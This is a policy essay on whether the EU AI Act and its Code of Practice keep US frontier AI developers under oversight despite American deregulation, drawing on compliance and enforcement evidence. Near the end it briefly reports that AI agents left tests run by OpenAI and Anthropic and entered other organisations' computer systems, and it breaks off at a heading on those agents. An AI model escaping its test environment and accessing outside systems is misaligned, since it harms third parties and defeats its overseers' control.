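# Foreign AI regulation as a check on US deregulation: does the EU AI Act keep American frontier developers under oversight?

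## How a foreign law can bind a company at home

EU lawmakers adopted the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in spring 2024. It covers companies that sell AI in Europe, wherever they are based. That includes American frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. For the most powerful models, the Act's binding duties include safety testing and incident reporting (Geo News, *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models*, 2026). American developers that sell in Europe owe these duties even though the United States has no equivalent federal law and has lost some of its lighter federal oversight since January 2025.

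One claim, the persistence claim, is that foreign law keeps US developers under oversight after the US withdraws its own rules. A second, the rebuilding claim, is that the compliance work these companies do for foreign regulators makes US oversight easier to restore later, because a new US rule could draw on existing staff, documents, tests and reporting channels. Either claim could be true without the other. A company might comply fully with EU law and produce nothing a US agency could use, or the EU might drop its rules while companies keep the testing teams they hired to meet them.

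Both claims matter because a government can end oversight much faster than it can build it. A president can revoke an executive order with one signature, but to replace it, an agency has to hire people who know how to test a model, and officials have to write rules and defend them. Anything binding needs Congress, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) noted. Any estimate of how long this would take in Washington is a guess, but the EU's timetable gives some idea. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and lawmakers took three years to adopt it. More than a year later, Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, still described many of the instruments for carrying it out as under development.

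### The American reversals

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, which had required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Its aim was "a minimally burdensome national policy framework", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025). On June 2, 2026, he signed an order under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to test their most capable models before release. On September 29, 2026, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press.

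The last two steps partly restore oversight, though neither creates a duty. The June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by crediting the administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers, and under a later clause its testing scheme may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

Anu Bradford (2025), a professor at Columbia Law School, called the American retreat a blow to people worried about the risks of AI and an opportunity for Europe to take a leading role in shaping the technology. That hope rests on a theory she published in 2012, and the persistence claim is largely an application of it.

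### Bradford's theory

Bradford (2012) argued in the article *The Brussels Effect* that the EU was exporting its rules on antitrust, privacy, health and the environment without needing other nations' cooperation. A book with the same name followed in 2020. Patrin (2021) summarised the idea in a review of the book, *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*: under specific conditions, the EU shapes regulation around the world by setting strict standards for its own internal market.

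The Brussels effect has two forms. In the de facto form, companies follow EU rules outside the EU because one worldwide practice costs them less than several. In the de jure form, governments outside the EU write EU-style rules into their own law. In the account given in *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), companies adopt the rules first and legislators follow. A firm that has already paid to meet the EU standard has a reason to ask its own government for the same standard, because domestic rivals that do not export have not paid to meet it. The Cato Institute's review of Bradford's 2020 book gave the example of American technology firms that first worried about the cost of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and then lobbied Congress to use it as a template.

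The rebuilding claim is a weaker version of this second step. It requires only that companies find a domestic rule cheaper to meet, and perhaps less worth fighting, once they have done similar work for the EU. They do not have to lobby for regulation.

The de facto effect is voluntary, since no EU rule obliges a company to treat Americans as it treats Europeans. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes the law's reach beyond EU borders, which is a legal obligation, from voluntary adoption by companies. The AI Act can impose obligations on a developer in San Francisco for a model it sells in Paris. Whether a user in Ohio also benefits depends on five conditions that Bradford sets out.

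The regulator needs a large market, and its leverage over a firm depends on how much of the firm's business is there. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had almost no effect on American carmakers, who sold virtually no cars in Europe. Japanese and Korean manufacturers, which had a strong presence there, adjusted. A home government can also reduce this leverage by restricting foreign access to a firm's products. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) describes how Washington directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. If Europeans are barred from using a model, the EU cannot put pressure on its maker by threatening to withhold market access.

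The regulator also needs capacity, meaning expert staff and the power to punish or exclude firms that disobey. Bradford's evidence that the EU has this capacity includes its record fines on Microsoft and Intel. But she found it strongest in trade and competition policy and weakest in foreign and security policy, where member states have kept much of their authority. Frontier AI involves both kinds of policy because it is a commercial product that governments also treat as a security problem.

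The regulator must also prefer strict rules. A company that wants a single worldwide practice has to follow the strictest rule it faces, so a lenient regulator's rules don't spread abroad. Until the 1980s the United States, not the EU, set the global norms for consumer and environmental protection, and European firms adjusted to them. The US again set the highest standard after the Enron scandal, this time for corporate governance, with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

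The fourth condition is that the rule applies to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, so a firm must either meet a food safety rule or give up those customers. Capital moves more easily. Bradford observed that if the EU taxed financial transactions, traders could take their business to financial centres outside the EU.

These four conditions let the EU regulate foreign companies that sell in Europe. Its rules change what those companies do elsewhere only if their conduct is also indivisible, meaning that they cannot split it by market, or cannot do so at a reasonable cost. Sometimes the obstacle is economic. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the product, and Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95% of its production. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. When the Commission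 prohibited General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, it ended the deal worldwide, although American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. The obstacle can also be technical. American farmers could grow genetically modified crops for the home market and other varieties for Europe, but they would have to keep fields, equipment, storage and shipping separate, and some found it easier to grow only what the EU had approved.

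Many business activities are divisible. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs so they could sell different versions at different prices in different places. A company that gives its French employees French holidays need not give them to its staff in Texas. Bradford also warned that indivisibility may not last, because a firm that cannot separate its markets today has a reason to find a way to do so. That is a serious qualification for software companies.

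### One version or two

Indivisibility is really a comparison of costs. Suppose a firm has decided to stay in the European market. It must then pay to comply there whatever it does elsewhere, so that cost, call it F, drops out of the choice. Two others remain. D is the cost of running two versions side by side: separate development, duplicate records, the risk of sending the wrong version to the wrong customer. X is the cost of giving the stricter version to everyone else, which includes slower launches, higher running costs and customers lost outside Europe. The firm applies the EU rule everywhere when D is greater than X. (It stays in Europe at all only if its European profits exceed F plus the smaller of D and X.)

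Suppose a developer has one model and customers in both Europe and the United States (the figures here are invented). European law requires it to test the model before release, which costs $20 million. Training and maintaining a second, untested model for Americans would cost $60 million. Delaying the American launch for a few weeks until the test results are in loses only $5 million in sales, so the developer releases the tested model to everyone. Americans then benefit from a test that no American law requires. The duty is indivisible because it applies to the model itself, and the same model serves all users.

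Suppose European law also requires a label telling users that they are dealing with an AI system. The developer can check each user's location and show the label only in Europe for $100,000. Showing it in the United States too would cost $3 million because some customers would leave, so the developer shows it only in Europe. This duty is divisible, meaning the firm can meet it for EU users without changing what it does for others.

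Both results depend on the assumptions, and a single change is enough to reverse each of them.

| Duty (all figures invented) | Cost of two versions (D) | Cost of extending the EU rule (X) | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release; Americans would need a second model | $60 million | $5 million | One tested model for everyone |
| Test before release; Americans can have the same model earlier | $2 million | $5 million | Launches in the US first |
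| AI label; American users dislike it | $100,000 | $3 million | Label in Europe only |
| AI label; American users ignore it | $100,000 | $10,000 | Label everywhere |

An early American launch weakens the claim that oversight persists. Even if a developer can't practically make a separate model for Europe, it may be able to release the same model at home immediately and in Europe after the tests. Americans may later benefit from what the testers find, since the tests cover the model they use. But they will have used it before testing was finished, which a duty to test before release is meant to prevent.

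Conversely, as with the harmless label, a firm may apply a duty worldwide even when it could limit compliance to the market that requires it, because treating markets differently isn't worth the effort.

### What two papers predicted in 2022

Two 2022 papers applied this reasoning to the Commission's draft of the AI Act. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), the more confident of the two, tentatively concluded that both forms of the Brussels effect were likely for parts of the law. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the de facto effect mostly among large American technology companies with "high-risk" systems, the draft's term for AI in sensitive uses. They cited an estimate that such systems made up 5–15% of the EU market. They considered medical devices, some worker management systems and certain legal technology strong candidates for the effect,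 but thought credit scoring and many government uses were weak ones because those markets tend to be regional.

Their main reason was the cost of offering a separate product in other markets. If compliance requires changing a basic feature early in development, a firm that wants to sell a different version elsewhere has to split the product at that point and maintain both versions from then on. They thought requirements on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity were particularly likely to spread.

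They were more cautious about predicting that governments would copy EU rules, at least in the American case, and judged this de jure effect more likely in China than in the United States. But they also described the mechanism that the rebuilding claim depends on. Where companies already follow EU rules in a country, a similar law there adds less burden for companies that serve both markets, and the government has more incentive to pass one.

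Alex Engler was more sceptical in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published the same year. He expected a clear effect on AI inside products that governments already regulate, such as medical devices and industrial machinery, because manufacturers save money by running one production line. Even there, he thought foreign companies, foreign governments and international standards bodies would help write the detailed rules. For AI in hiring, education or credit, he distinguished connected platforms from local software. LinkedIn cannot easily isolate its recommendation models by country, because they learn from one worldwide network of users, so a change made for Europe would tend to affect everyone. Engler noted that code is far easier to vary than a production line, so a vendor that builds separate hiring models for each client could follow the EU rules for its European clients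 and choose which of them to apply elsewhere.

He considered that vendor's duties separately. Automatic logging might spread beyond the EU, since a developer that has built it once can switch it on everywhere and may find the records valuable. Human oversight and active quality management cost money for each system, so he expected many companies to skip them outside the EU. If he was right, companies will tend to meet the more expensive requirements only in Europe, and those are often the ones that involve a person closely examining what the system does.

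Engler, the sceptic, was more confident than Siegmann and Anderljung that chatbot labels would spread beyond Europe. He expected most websites to tell all their visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, because a separate European chatbot would be more trouble than a line of text, though he thought phone apps made for particular countries might differ. Siegmann and Anderljung saw only a modest chance that labels would spread, which they based on the possibility that removing them elsewhere could come to look dishonest.

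Neither paper settles much about frontier developers. Siegmann and Anderljung only briefly discussed "foundation models", the general-purpose systems from which other companies build products. They wrote that such models might experience a de facto effect and that lawmakers might yet add specific requirements for them. Engler's three categories left them out. By his reasoning, a frontier model looks more like LinkedIn than like a hiring tool, since one trained system serves users in many countries. That favours the persistence claim for duties that concern the model, but not necessarily for duties that concern the service around it, which a company can vary by country.

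The de jure prediction has fared poorly so far. The think tank CEPA found that few countries had copied the AI Act. It cited the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who sees the law as a patchwork of product safety audits, fundamental rights tests and voluntary codes that other countries struggle to use. In 2025, Crum thought it was too early to judge, but expected governments to watch one another and borrow selectively, with no single rule-setter. That outcome would disappoint anyone who hoped Washington would copy the Act, but it would weaken the rebuilding claim less, because that claim requires only that some parts of the Act be usable.

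### Duty, practice and the ability to check

After a government abandons its own oversight, a legal duty, a company practice and a government's ability to check on companies can each remain, but they differ greatly in value.

American developers' duties under the AI Act survived the revocation of Biden's order because EU law created them and only the EU can repeal them. But the developers owe these duties to European authorities, so American agencies cannot enforce them.

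A company practice is what the firm actually does, including for customers to whom it has no legal obligation. Most of the protection Americans get from European law has to come from such practices, and it lasts only as long as extending it to them makes financial sense for the company. It could end without any change in the law if separating users by country became cheaper, or if a competitor launched early and made delaying a release more expensive.

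To check on a company, a government needs people who understand the tests, access to the model, and the power to demand answers the company would rather not give. The US kept more of this ability than the revocation of Biden's order suggests. The Biden administration's testing body, the AI Safety Institute, survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that CAISI has a significant concentration of technical expertise and that, under voluntary agreements, it evaluates models before release for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks.

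So Washington kept much of the expertise but lacks the powers. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to CAISI by agreement, and in May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would do the same. According to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026), the details later disappeared from the department's website. Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety advocacy group Future of Life Institute, welcomed the June order in comments that Geo News carried, but said that government must also be able to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk. CAISI cannot block a release under a voluntary agreement, and a company that stops cooperating breaks no law.

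## What the AI Act required of American developers while US policy reversed

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models took effect on August 2, 2025, a little over six months after Trump revoked Biden's order. Every model released from that date had to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but the European Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2, 2026. Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

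The delay makes the persistence claim easier to test. For a year, companies had a duty, but no regulator could punish them for ignoring it. Since August 2026, ignoring the same duty has carried fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. If companies' conduct changed between the two periods, the duty alone was not enough.

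### The duties in Articles 53 to 55

A general-purpose AI model, or GPAI model, is one that people can use for many tasks and build into many products. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for every company that provides one. The company must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. It must give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting opt-outs by owners who don't want their work mined for data. And it must publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office. Open-source models are exempt from the two documentation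 duties unless they belong to the Act's strictest class. Article 54 also requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

The Act's strictest class is for models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The experts who led drafting of the EU's code for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be affected. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold might soon capture hundreds of models and asked the Commission to update it.

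The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* text lists four further duties for developers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists a duty to notify the Commission that such a model exists.

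Article 55 requires a company to mitigate risk but does not define how much is enough. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document published on July 10, 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting this duty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

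A developer that follows the chapter first writes a safety framework, which is its plan for finding severe risks and deciding what to do about them. The framework must cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, the developer defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and describes the safeguards it would need at each level. It also estimates when its models will reach the next level. The developer sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of giving the framework final approval.

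Before selling a model in Europe, the developer identifies the risks, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be. Under Measure 4.2 it may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable with a margin for error. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and keep the model off the market or restrict it as necessary. It then explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report, which contains the evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For its most capable models, it normally updates the report at least every six months.

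The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights.

The procedure is demanding, but the developer makes the main judgement itself by choosing the criteria for acceptable risk, which it must then justify to the AI Office.

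### Which duties a company can confine to Europe

| Duty | Can the developer confine it to Europe? | What reaches Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes, it goes to European authorities | Nothing directly |
| Information for businesses building on the model | Yes | Whatever the developer chooses to share |
| Copyright policy | No, unless it trains a second model | A model trained under the same policy |
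| Public training summary | Only by blocking foreign visitors to a web page | The same page |
| Evaluation | No, if it sells the same model everywhere | A tested model, though perhaps after its US launch |
| Risk mitigation | Partly | Changes to the model itself; other safeguards can vary by country |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Any repairs that follow, but not the report |
| Security of the model | No | The same protection against theft |
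| Notification and EU representative | Yes | Nothing |

The copyright duty is hard to limit to Europe because a developer trains a model once and sells it in many countries. The law firm Steptoe (2024) noted that the duty applies wherever the training took place, as long as the model is on the EU market. If a developer's web crawler skips a site whose owner has opted out, the site's contents are also missing from the model that Americans use. American writers can read the training summary too, because it must appear on the developer's official website and on all the model's public distribution channels by the time of the European launch, as the law firm Slaughter and May explained.

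Some of the Code's example risk mitigations change the model for everybody, such as cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse certain requests. A company can vary others by country, such as filtering what users type and what the model answers, or limiting access to vetted customers. It would have little reason to do so for the worst risks. A filter against bioweapons requests that worked only in Europe would not protect Europeans from an attacker with an American account, so a developer would struggle to convince the AI Office that it was adequate. This argument is weaker for harms that fall mainly on the person using the product.

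Americans thus stand to gain from the testing and security work, but their government doesn't receive the results. EU law makes the information sent to the AI Office confidential, and no American agency has a right to see it. The US government may even be able to limit what the AI Office sees, because the Code lets a developer redact its Model Report where national security laws require it. The public may still learn about the models from independent evaluators. Signatories must normally give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to their models, and usually cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

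### Who signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the full Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, leaving out those on transparency and copyright, and Meta did not sign any of the chapters.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories to the code expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Five of the largest American companies signed anyway, in the same summer that the White House published its deregulatory AI Action Plan.

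The AI Act still binds Meta, which refused to sign the Code and so gave up a ready-made way to prove compliance. A company outside the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the Commission then assesses whether those means are adequate. Meta must therefore provide the same documentation, copyright policy and training summary as Google, and meet the Article 55 duties for any model with systemic risk. xAI is in the same position as Meta on transparency and copyright.

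Interest in the Act also extends beyond frontier developers. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* cited a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of AI disclosures by almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of the companies that mentioned the Act had their headquarters outside the EU, and more of these were based in the US than in any other country. The article did not give the number of companies that mentioned the Act, so nearly half could be a small group. A company can also cite a law in its annual report without changing its practices, and the article itself warned against treating such mentions as the real test.

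### Frameworks that came before the law

Developers were writing safety frameworks well before the EU required them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents. Anthropic has said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months.

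The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the Code with a single framework from each developer, not a separate European edition. OpenAI's framework dated from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May, before the Code was final. Meta's was dated July 14, four days after the Code was published. xAI's and Google DeepMind's versions came out in August and September, once the duties applied. Meta refused to sign the Code but still had a framework, which is hard to attribute to the Code.

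These dates support the main rival to the persistence claim, that the Code largely wrote down what companies already did. On this view, a developer that still tests its models in 2026 may be continuing a habit, and its conduct would look the same without the AI Act. Williams and Freund described the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the EU rules and for similar laws in California and New York. Anthropic said when it announced that it would sign the Code that the required frameworks built on its own policy. Even the Code's definition of "best practice" depends on what developers of these models accept as the best way to manage the models' risks.

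The rival explanation is convincing about where the practices came from, but less so about whether they will last, because a company can abandon a habit when it becomes expensive. The useful cases are those in which a developer wanted to drop something the law still required. Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision is the closest example.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0 (2026), removed a pledge in earlier versions to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The company argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It separated the plans it would carry out regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it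 "cannot commit to following" alone. It moved protection against model theft by the most capable states into the recommendations.

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the change, then came to view it more favourably. Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard, and it had added regular Risk Reports explaining why it considered its models safe enough to release. They also pointed out that a footnote in the old pledge had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same danger level without equivalent ones. Still, they thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

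As a signatory to the Code, however, Anthropic remains committed to Measure 4.2, under which it may proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The measure has no exception for competitors' actions. Williams and Freund worried that a future Risk Report might find the risk unacceptably high and justify deployment anyway. If such a report concerned the systemic risks of Anthropic's own model, deployment would breach the company's commitment under the Code, even if its voluntary policy allowed it.

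This seems to support the persistence claim, since a European rule survived after a company withdrew a similar public promise. But the protection is weaker than the comparison suggests. Anthropic sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and might try to make them depend on what its competitors do. It could also leave the Code, which is voluntary, and offer the Commission another way of complying with Article 55. That article requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but lacks the Code's explicit rule against proceeding when risks are unacceptable. There is also no public case of Measure 4.2 stopping a release, so it is unclear whether a company would comply if it had a valuable model ready and a rival was about to launch.

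There is firmer evidence in the paperwork. Version 3.0 states that Anthropic will use separate documents where the law requires something different from its voluntary policy. The main one is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company says helps it meet the EU Code as well as the California and New York laws. According to Williams and Freund, the February revision removed radiological and nuclear risks from the voluntary policy, along with references to cyber operations, which had never been a full category there. Anthropic's description of the compliance framework includes all three. So the company kept a public document on risks that its own policy no longer covered, and it did so to meet legal requirements. (Anthropic last updated its policy page on May 26, 2026, so parts of version 3.0 may since have changed.)

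Anthropic has one voluntary policy that applies worldwide and a second document for regulators, which Americans can also read. The second document covers the company's frontier models in general rather than a European product line. EU law is only part of the reason this document exists, because two American states require something similar. Anthropic also offered a rival explanation when it wrote that much of the compliance framework reflected "practices we've followed for years".

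The same difficulty arises with Anthropic's reports on individual models. Developers already published "system cards", which describe a model's abilities and test results. Anthropic's new Risk Reports add an overall judgement of the risk, and the company promised one every three to six months. Williams and Freund found their contents broadly consistent with what the Code and California's law require developers to report. Anthropic may have designed the reports to meet both sets of requirements, or it may have wanted to replace the pledge it had dropped. In March 2026 Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, although several had signed the same Code. Signatories need not publish their full reports, because the Code requires those only for the AI Office, and a public summary only as far as one is necessary to assess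 or reduce systemic risk.

### The training summary

The duty to publish a summary of training data is a clearer test of the Act's effect. Leading developers were not publishing these summaries voluntarily, so if they do now, habit cannot be the reason. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) wrote in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that developers had become more secretive about their data as competition increased and they tried to avoid liability.

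The template required little of developers by the standards of those who had campaigned for it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) called it a "common minimal baseline". The advocacy group Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the template accepted broad ranges in place of exact figures, and that major developers were releasing new models in the EU without meeting even this reduced standard. All three companies that Open Future criticised had signed the Code.

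In March 2026, seven months after the duty took effect, Blankvoort and colleagues could find no summary from any leading developer, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. They found five summaries to assess, mostly from open-source projects, and judged that all but Microsoft's, for its Phi model, met the Act's standard. Small research teams had managed the task, so cost is a poor excuse for not publishing. The researchers presumed that the large companies were taking advantage of the Commission's lack of enforcement powers.

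By August 7, 2026, five days after the Commission gained those powers, many more companies had published summaries, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a report from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work. A later count in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 missing ones. The rise in missing summaries does not necessarily mean that compliance got worse, because the lab was tracking more models and had said it would begin treating some related models as separate.

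The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency (how much information it gives) and usefulness (whether anyone could act on it). The method comes from a peer-reviewed paper by the same researchers, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). For the five frontier developers, the later count looked like this:

| Developer | Signed the Code's transparency chapter? | Summaries found | Transparency grade | Usefulness grade | Models listed as missing |
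|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 7 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | Yes | 9 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Google | Yes | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| xAI | No | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| Meta | No | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |

(The totals include two summaries, one each from OpenAI and Anthropic, that the lab had not yet graded.)

Meta and xAI had refused to sign the Code's transparency chapter, yet they published summaries and neither had a model on the missing list. Google had signed, but it had the most models on the list of the five companies, partly because it publishes one document for a whole family of models, which the lab does not always accept. Signing seems to have made little difference to whether a company published. The legal duty and the date the Commission could begin enforcing it fit the evidence better. Anthropic's record over time shows a similar pattern. The lab listed its models from Claude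 Opus 4.1 to the 4.6 generation as missing summaries, but found them for Opus 4.7 and several later models.

The timing does not prove that fear of fines caused the change, since companies may have needed time to collect the information and lawyers may have disagreed about which models the duty covered. But the improvement came late and the quality was poor, as one would expect from companies doing the minimum to avoid punishment. In August the lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for domains. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without stating which version, so an author could not check whether a particular page was included. Some summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with the model's documentation.

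The grades reflect the lab's own reading of the law, and the Commission may read it more leniently. The researchers also want more disclosure, which could make them grade more strictly. Their less subjective findings, such as whether a document exists or names a website, are harder to dispute.

For the persistence claim, this is the best evidence that foreign law can change what American developers do without help from Washington. The duty led companies to publish documents they had not previously offered, including two companies that had rejected the Code's terms. But in the seven months to March, it produced almost nothing from the companies it mattered most for, which counts against the stronger version of the claim, that foreign law protects Americans simply by being in force.

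Developers may be unusually reluctant to publish detailed training summaries, because they face copyright lawsuits over their data and the summaries could help the people suing them. Safety tests carry less of that risk, so companies might comply more readily with the duties on evaluation and security. Outsiders can't easily check whether they do, because much of the evidence goes to the AI Office in confidence.

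### Keeping products out of Europe

A developer that finds European rules too burdensome can also launch late in Europe or not launch there at all. The best-known examples in AI came before the GPAI duties applied, and the companies were usually concerned about a different law.

Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees Google's compliance with EU privacy law, had said in June that it had not seen the company's assessment of the privacy risks. In June 2024 Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after the same regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta released a more limited version there in March 2025. In July 2024 Meta also announced that it would withhold from the EU its next Llama models that handle images as well as text,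 and complained that European regulation was unpredictable. The use of Europeans' data was again the main obstacle.

In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back from the EU a set of AI features for its devices, called Apple Intelligence, because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest technology platforms to work with rival products. European iPhone users received the features in spring 2025.

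These delays should not be counted as effects of the AI Act, but they show that a large company can run a product in the United States for months without offering it in Europe. Most of the delays ended, though. Google, Meta and Apple wanted European customers for these products, so the regulators kept their leverage.

The Code does little about models launched in America before Europe. Developers who follow it assess risk throughout a model's life, including during development, but it ties the full assessment and the Model Report to the European launch. The AI Office might therefore receive the report after Americans had been using the model for months.

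## The first enforcement requests and the question of where EU law stops

Until August 2, 2026, the AI Office had to rely on developers' cooperation. It can now demand answers and punish a company that refuses. It first used these powers within weeks. That summer, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had left tests run by OpenAI and Anthropic and entered other organisations' computer systems. The incidents tested the persistence claim unusually directly, because American companies had caused a serious safety problem that no general federal law on AI required them to report, while EU law at least arguably did.

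### From a question to a fine

The AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models and leaves most other AI systems to national authorities, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Its enforcement normally starts with a request under Article 91 of the Act for documents or other information it needs to check that a company is meeting its duties. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, each request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

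If the answers are not enough, the Office can demand access to the model and evaluate it under Article 92. It can then require the company under Article 93 to correct a problem and, in serious cases, to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The last step is a fine under Article 101 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

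The Office can fine a company without going through the whole sequence. It can also fine a company for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation. CAISI, the American testing body, has no comparable power.

The Office has few people for this work. It employed about 125 in autumn 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described a new team of 38 to monitor AI companies. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considered the staffing far too low, as did Harshvardhan Pandit, one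 of the researchers who graded the training summaries.

### The requests of August 24

The Mondaq briefing dates the first requests to August 29, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to August 24. The earlier date is almost certainly right. On August 26, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* carried an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post about the requests, which Virkkunen published that weekend, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*.

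One set of requests concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests but did not name them. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close contact with some for months.

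The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. These companies had not published the training summary that the Act requires, or had not answered the Office's informal questions, so friendlier methods had already failed with them. (Boursorama and The New Indian Express gave the figure of more than 30 for all the requests together.)

The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thought made them sound easier than they were. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv reported that a company that does not reply can expect a second request, and a fine if it ignores that one too.

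### Agents that left their tests

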